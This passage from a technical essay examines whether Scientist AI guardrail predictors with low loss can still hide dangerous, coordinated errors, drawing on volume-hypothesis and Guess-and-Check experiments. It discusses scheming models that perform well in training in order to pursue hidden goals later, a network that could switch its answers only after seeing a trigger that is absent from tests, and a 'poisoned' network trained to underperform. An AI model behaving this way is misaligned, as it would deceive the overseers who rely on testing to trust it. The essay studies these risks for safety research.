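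|---|---|---|
| One in a million | None | 100% |
| 1% | 0.71 | 26% |
| 10% | 0.22 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.5% |

This is much better than leaving the weight to chance. With τ at 10 per cent, a predictor that understated harm this badly on every safety question would have an excess loss of at least 0.38 nats, which would be easy to notice.

The requirement helps much less if only a few of the safety questions matter, because getting all of those wrong barely raises the average loss. Suppose there are a million safety questions with equal weight, τ is 10 per cent, and a disaster depends on 100 of them. Getting all 100 wrong adds 0.000038 nats to the loss. If training consisted entirely of safety questions, it would still add only 0.00038 nats.

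Harms that require many errors can also add little to the training loss. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the harm requires a mental-health chatbot's guardrail to approve harmful replies on 100 occasions for each of 100 users, or 10,000 false answers in deployment. How much these errors add to the training loss depends on their share of the weight. If they are 10,000 out of ten billion equally weighted safety questions, and τ is 10 per cent, they add about 0.0000004 nats in total. Bengio and colleagues therefore also need their separate argument that such coordinated errors are rare among predictors with the same loss.

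Developers could give the 100 questions that matter 1 per cent of the total weight, but they would have to identify those questions in advance. Getting all 100 wrong would then add 0.038 nats to the loss, so an excess loss of 0.01 would rule that out. The requirement also means that questions that differ only by a permitted reshuffling of possible futures must have equal weight, so some of the extra weight would have to go to counterparts of the questions that matter.

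### When the optimum is known

Developers could infer much more about safety from a model's loss if they knew the lowest possible loss. For natural text, they can only put a lower bound on a predictor's excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds that minimum. If a second predictor's loss is 0.05 nats lower on the same distribution, the first predictor's excess is at least 0.05 nats. A safety argument needs an upper bound on the excess, which comparing models can't provide.

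For small problems, a computer can guarantee that a fit is close to the best possible one. Mlodozeniec and Frei divide the possible parameter values of a scaling law into boxes and calculate a lower bound on the fitting error in each. They rewrite the formula so that raising any parameter never lowers a prediction on the data, so two opposite corners of a box bound every prediction inside it. Their algorithm discards boxes that cannot beat the best fit found so far and splits the others until the remaining uncertainty is as small as desired. This is practical with five parameters, but the worst-case work grows exponentially with the number of parameters, which makes the method infeasible for a network with billions of weights.

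Another proposal is to train a predictor on synthetic worlds drawn from a known prior, so that developers can calculate the optimal score and compare the predictor's score with it. On the hidden-state problem of Agarwal and colleagues, a transformer's average divergence from the optimal predictions was 0.0001 nats. That average would allow an error as large as reporting 0.01 instead of 0.9 on at most one question in 38,000. This result is much stronger than any available for natural language, but it does not exclude such an error on one question in a million.

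Scientist AI has an advantage here because its objective is zero at the posterior by definition, so developers would not have to estimate any entropy. However, requiring that only the posterior reaches zero doesn't determine how large the errors can be when the objective is small. For example, an objective that averages the fourth power of each question's divergence would meet this requirement, but a value of 0.0001 would be compatible with a divergence of 0.1 nats on every question. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact objective open, so a concrete design would need its own version of the inequality between loss and error.

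Developers could also look for failures directly by running the predictor in many synthetic worlds, each time for as long as they intend to deploy it. If it completes n independent runs without a dangerous error, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the chance of a dangerous error in another run is below 3/n. Showing that the chance is below one in a million would take three million runs, which is a lot of computation but possible in principle.

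Both kinds of test assume that deployment is a draw from the same distribution as the tests. If it is, a predictor cannot behave well in the tests and badly afterwards, because nothing distinguishes the two. But a useful predictor has to read real-world text, which contains dates, news and other evidence that developers might be unable to imitate. For instance, a network could change its answers only after reading the factors of a number too large for its developers to factor. No synthetic world would contain those factors, so the network could match the theoretical optimum in every test and still give any answer once the factors appeared.

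## Whether training favours dangerous predictors among those of equal loss

A dangerous pattern of errors can add so little to the average loss that the loss does not reveal it, so Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce one. They bound the probability of this by C_bad × R_shell, where R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band at random initialization and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They offer a structural argument that R_shell is small, but concede that "it has not yet been formally established for specific scenarios".

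### Ten thousand errors

In the paper's example of a mental-health chatbot, the harm requires 10,000 false answers from the guardrail. Suppose that one in a hundred predictors within a loss band makes any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that make all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper calls its value of 0.01 "merely illustrative", and the theorem does not assume independence, so 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is not an estimate of R_shell.

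Predictors in the same band can differ in how they spread their disagreement with the posterior over a vast number of questions. Appendix B of the paper treats each question as one dimension, so that a predictor's errors form a vector. If the vector points in a uniformly random direction in d dimensions, then on average a fraction m/d of its squared length lies in the m dimensions that matter for the harm. With a million dimensions, of which 10,000 matter, the average is 1 per cent. If a predictor is dangerous only when that fraction is at least 2 per cent, the appendix's formula puts the dangerous share below e⁻¹⁹⁵⁷, or about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. The share is so small because random fluctuations almost cancel out over so many dimensions, which makes even double the average extremely unlikely.

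In simplified notation, the bound on the dangerous share of a band after training is

exp(K_train + K_init + ln N − dΨ).

The last term, dΨ, is the exponent from the geometry, 1,957 in the example. N is the number of different error patterns that would cause the harm. K_init measures how much more likely these patterns are under the network's real initialization than under the uniform reference, and K_train measures how much more likely training then makes them. The bound is useful only if dΨ is larger than the sum of the other three terms.

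### One weight behind every answer

Because a network's answers share weights, its errors need not be independent. Suppose one weight lowers the estimated risk in all 10,000 answers, and random initialization makes that weight large enough to get the answers past the guardrail in one network out of a hundred. Each error still has probability 0.01, but the errors now occur together, so the share of dangerous networks is 0.01 instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

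Even partial sharing changes the result enormously. Suppose an answer goes wrong when the sum of two Gaussian quantities exceeds a threshold. One quantity is common to all the answers and the other is separate for each, and the threshold gives every single error a probability of 0.01:

| Part of the variance that the answers share | Share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
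| Half | About 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| All | 0.01 |

This effect belongs in the K_init term of the appendix's bound. If the dangerous share is e⁻¹⁹⁵⁷ under the uniform reference but 0.01 under the real initialization, K_init must be at least 1,952, which cancels nearly the whole exponent. Some large correction of this kind seems hard to avoid, because small changes to a billion weights can move a network's answers in at most a billion independent directions, and natural language contains far more possible questions than that.

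Experiments have found both independent and correlated errors. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained many copies of small image classifiers and found that errors on different test images were roughly independent. Multiplying the error rates for single images gave a good estimate of how often a network misclassified several of them. The errors of the 100 copies of BERT were correlated. On sentences that swapped subject and object, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent and averaged 19. If errors on, say, a thousand such sentences had been independent, nearly all copies would have scored between 15 and 23 per cent. Questions about one kind of harm are probably more like these sentences than like unrelated pictures of digits.

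The shared weight does not refute the theorem. R_shell counts whole predictors under the network's own initialization, so it would be at least 0.01. With C_bad = 10, the bound would then be at least 10 per cent, which is not very reassuring.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that broad deviations tend to move a predictor into a different loss band. A weight that lowers every estimate of harm causes errors on all the safety questions, not just the 10,000 that matter, which would noticeably raise the training loss. But a weight that acts only in long conversations with vulnerable users would raise it much less. Nobody knows how often randomly initialized networks with a given loss contain such a selective mechanism, so R_shell is unknown.

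Moving to a higher band doesn't remove a predictor from the calculation either, because R_shell is the dangerous share of the worst band. An untrained network whose outputs hardly depend on its input gives nearly the same estimate of harm with and without a release. The guardrail blocks a release only when the two estimates differ enough, so it approves almost everything. If the guardrail supervises a chatbot that tends to give harmful replies, most untrained predictors could count as dangerous, and R_shell could be close to 1.

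Appendix B suggests that initial logits near zero should make dangerous false negatives less likely. This is true if the guardrail blocks whenever the estimated probability of harm exceeds a small threshold, but not if it compares two estimates that are both near one half. The appendix's band-by-band version of the bound avoids the worst-band problem by weighting each band by the chance that training is in it, so only the low-loss bands matter much for a finished predictor.

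Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that, for low-loss bands, their exponent can fall sharply if the dangerous deviations lie along flat directions of the loss. Suppose the loss is 100a² + 0.01b² for two weights a and b. Among settings with a loss very close to 1, a never exceeds 0.1 but b can be as large as 10. If a predictor is dangerous when b is above 5, a third of these settings are dangerous. A mechanism shared by many answers is a flat direction like b if it raises the loss only slightly.

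### What training could add

Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be modest because consequence-invariant training could favour dangerous predictors only if danger happens to correlate with features the training responds to, such as gradients and curvature. K_train is the logarithm of the largest such correlation. For example, if one predictor in a million is dangerous overall, but one in a thousand is dangerous among those with unusually low curvature, K_train is at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

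They expect K_train to grow with the number of errors that a harm requires, not with the much larger number of possible questions. With 10,000 errors, K_train could then be around 10,000, which would allow training to multiply the dangerous share by up to e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴³. That would hardly matter if the initial share were 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, but if it were 0.01, a factor of 100 would make the bound useless. A limit on this factor is therefore reassuring only together with an estimate of the initial share that accounts for shared weights.

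### Counting goals instead of errors

Carlsmith discusses a counting argument for the opposite conclusion in *Scheming AIs*. Many different long-term goals would give a capable model a reason to perform well in training in order to pursue them later. Far fewer goals lead to good performance for its own sake. Among goals that lead to equally good performance, training therefore seems more likely to produce one of the first kind. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which the number of such goals is a reason to take this possibility seriously even though not every goal is equally likely.

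In a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both.

Such a count can fail badly, as results from Mingard and colleagues show. They trained networks to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, and tested them on 100 images. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to label these images. More than half of the labellings contain between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10²⁵ contains three or fewer. Counting labellings therefore predicts an error rate of about 50 per cent, but the trained networks averaged 1.88 per cent.

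The same objection applies to the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. That estimate also comes from counting patterns of answers, and by that count a network that gets 98 test images right is extremely rare. But a pattern that is rare among all possible patterns can still be produced by a large share of a network's possible weight settings.

Counting goals has a similar problem. Suppose an honest predictor takes 100 bits to specify, and each of 1,000 predictors with different long-term goals takes 115 bits. If each extra bit halves the share of weight settings that produce a predictor, the 1,000 predictors together have only about 3 per cent as many settings as the honest one. If they took 105 bits each, they would together have about 31 times as many as the honest one. The number of goals matters much less than how compactly a network can represent each predictor, which neither counting argument measures.

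### Whether gradient descent samples weights at random

Counting weight settings predicts the outcome of training only if training selects each kind of setting roughly in proportion to how many there are. Researchers call this assumption the volume hypothesis. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that training gives the same result as drawing random weights until a setting fits the data. If this were exactly true for every loss band, training would leave the dangerous share of each band unchanged, so C_bad would be 1 and the outcome would depend only on R_shell.

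Scherlis and Belrose (2025) note in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent, would eventually sample weights with a density proportional to their initial density times exp(−loss). Two settings of the weights with the same loss would therefore keep the ratio of their initial densities, but reaching this distribution would take unrealistically long for a real network.

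In experiments by Mingard and colleagues, ordinary gradient descent came close to drawing weights at random and keeping those that fit the training data. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 1.9 million weights, and learned the odd-or-even task from 10,000 images. They trained it a million times from different initial weights, stopping each run when it classified every training image correctly. They then compared the networks' labellings of 100 test images with a million samples from a Gaussian process, which approximates that random procedure for a very wide network.

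The same few dozen labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both gradient descent and random sampling. Their probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for gradient descent and 1.61 per cent for the random samples. Results were broadly similar with other optimizers, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and with a recurrent network on film reviews.

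The agreement is impressive, but it concerns the most common outcomes. About 2.3 per cent of the training runs ended with labellings that did not appear in the million random samples. Training could make a rare kind of predictor thousands of times more common without affecting the overall agreement. The experiment also compared networks with equal training accuracy, whose losses can differ, and approximated random sampling instead of carrying it out.

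Direct random sampling becomes impractical as the number of training examples grows. If a random network has an even chance of classifying each example correctly, fitting 30 independent examples takes about a billion attempts. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues tried it on very simple tasks, using a method called Guess and Check. They found that the resulting networks generalized about as well as those trained by gradient descent, and that wider networks did better.

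*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Peleg and Hein later identified confounding factors in that experiment. In Peleg and Hein's own tests, Guess and Check generalized worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks, and extra width helped only gradient descent.

Alexander and colleagues prove that the two methods can differ in a simpler model, matrix factorization. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from a few linear measurements, and the network represents it as a product of weight matrices. With a linear or other antisymmetric activation, Guess and Check becomes no better than chance as the width grows. In the linear case, this happens because the entries of a product of very wide random matrices are almost independent Gaussians, so fitting the known measurements does not help predict the others.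 Other work shows that gradient descent from a small initialization generalizes well on this task.

Depth has the opposite effect. For linear networks with normalized Gaussian weights, Alexander and colleagues prove that Guess and Check improves with depth until it generalizes perfectly. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so random draws already tend to produce low-rank solutions. Their experiments confirm both effects and show that gradient descent does well throughout.

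The result for wide factorizations weakens the argument for a small C_bad. The training loss contains no term for the unseen measurements, yet among solutions that fit equally well, gradient descent strongly favours the rare ones that predict those measurements correctly. Enrichment can therefore be large even without a direct signal. The favoured solutions in this case were good ones, and nothing suggests that gradient descent similarly favours dangerous predictors because they are dangerous. It might favour them indirectly if they tended to be simpler.

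### Measuring the volume of larger networks

Scherlis and Belrose studied larger networks by estimating local volume, the probability that random initialization lands in a region around a trained network where the predictions stay nearly the same. They moved from the trained weights in many random directions, each time until the average divergence from the original predictions exceeded 0.01 nats. They tested networks with 4,810 and 3.4 million weights, and Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million. For Pythia, the estimated probability was 1 in 10³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

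One of their tests bears on hidden misbehaviour. They trained two versions of the network with 3.4 million weights to classify images, and gave one of them an extra objective that rewarded poor performance on a separate set. Both had a low loss on the ordinary training data, but the "poisoned" version generalized worse and had a smaller local volume. Random weights were therefore less likely to produce the poisoned version than the ordinary one, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The poisoned version had the larger volume for much of training, but its loss was also higher then. They hope that similar measurements might eventually detect hidden behaviour such as scheming.

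The estimates are too imprecise to calculate R_shell. Comparing two volumes near 10⁻³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ to within a factor of ten requires an exponent accurate to about one part in 360 million. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true values. Most samples greatly underestimate the volume, because a few unusually long directions contribute almost all of it and a random search rarely finds them.

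They consider their results "broadly consistent" with the volume hypothesis, but think its strongest version is probably false for real networks. Near a minimum, gradient descent shrinks differences along steep directions much faster than along flat ones, so the final distribution does not depend only on the initial density and the loss. They find it more plausible that the probability of training ending in a whole low-loss region is proportional to that region's volume. They suggest that optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's updates, partly undo the advantage of large-volume functions. If so, C_bad depends on the optimizer as well as the objective.

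### Why simple functions occupy more volume

A theorem in *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) explains why random weights can generalize. It concerns ReLU networks drawn uniformly from all bounded weight settings that fit the training data. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can represent the true function. A larger network of width W and depth D can contain the small one in many ways, and most of its remaining weights can vary without affecting the result. These settings take up so much volume that a random draw usually predicts well. With n training examples, the drawn network's error rate on new inputs is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms.

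For example, for a target of width 10 and depth 3 inside a network of width 1,000 and depth 10, the formula gives an error rate of about 1 per cent with 30 million examples. Madhow and Wang also prove a weaker bound for data in which an adversary has changed some labels. The network must fit the false labels exactly, but it can do so with narrow exceptions that leave its other answers mostly correct.

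A predictor with an error rate of 1 per cent could still make 10,000 dangerous errors among ten billion questions. The reasoning suggests that the rarest dangerous predictors should be those that need extra hidden units to recognize the guardrail's questions and falsify the answers, because the volume that the theorem guarantees them shrinks exponentially with the number of added units. This comparison is not conclusive, because the theorem gives only lower bounds on volume.

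The same reasoning is less reassuring for predictors that leave something out. In a loss band above the minimum, a network that has never learned to recognize gradual manipulation may be simpler than one that has, and so take up more volume. It would understate the risk in all 10,000 conversations, even though it has no aim. Bengio and colleagues exclude uncoordinated honest mistakes from their argument, but a single gap in a network's knowledge can produce errors that look coordinated.

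Frontier language models are thousands of times larger than Pythia 31M, and the best comparison of gradient descent with random sampling used a network of about two million weights. Experiments on small networks show that volume often predicts which functions training finds, but results on width and depth are mixed, so it is unsafe to assume the same for large networks.

### Trying to refute a small dangerous share

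Bengio and colleagues suggest testing their claim by independently initializing and training many predictors, then sorting them into narrow loss bands. Researchers would use red-teaming or adversarial search to look for dangerous predictors, especially in the bands where training tends to end. Finding many in one band would refute a proposed small value of R_shell, but finding none would not confirm it.

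R_shell is hard to sample because random initialization almost never produces a low loss. If the estimate for Pythia 31M is even roughly right, nobody will ever find a comparable network by drawing weights at random. Langevin dynamics or methods from statistical physics could search low-loss bands more efficiently, but researchers would have to show that these methods sample the bands fairly. Adversarial search, such as fine-tuning a safe predictor into a dangerous one with the same loss, can prove that a band contains dangerous predictors but can't measure how common they are.

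To look for signs of a large C_bad more directly, Appendix B proposes comparing networks with matched losses and checking whether gradients, curvature or the optimizer's internal state predict which ones are dangerous by some proxy measure. If they predict this well, that would be a warning that training could favour the dangerous networks. The BERT copies already give some reason for concern. Copies with similar performance in training fell into separate low-loss regions according to whether they used word order, so the position of a network's weights can carry information about its behaviour that is missing from the loss.

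A simpler test would count the dangerous predictors among those trained on synthetic worlds, without estimating either quantity. If 300 independent training runs produced none, researchers could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such runs produce a dangerous predictor. That would be useful evidence about small predictors trained in the same way, but a developer can probably afford to train a full-size predictor only once or twice.
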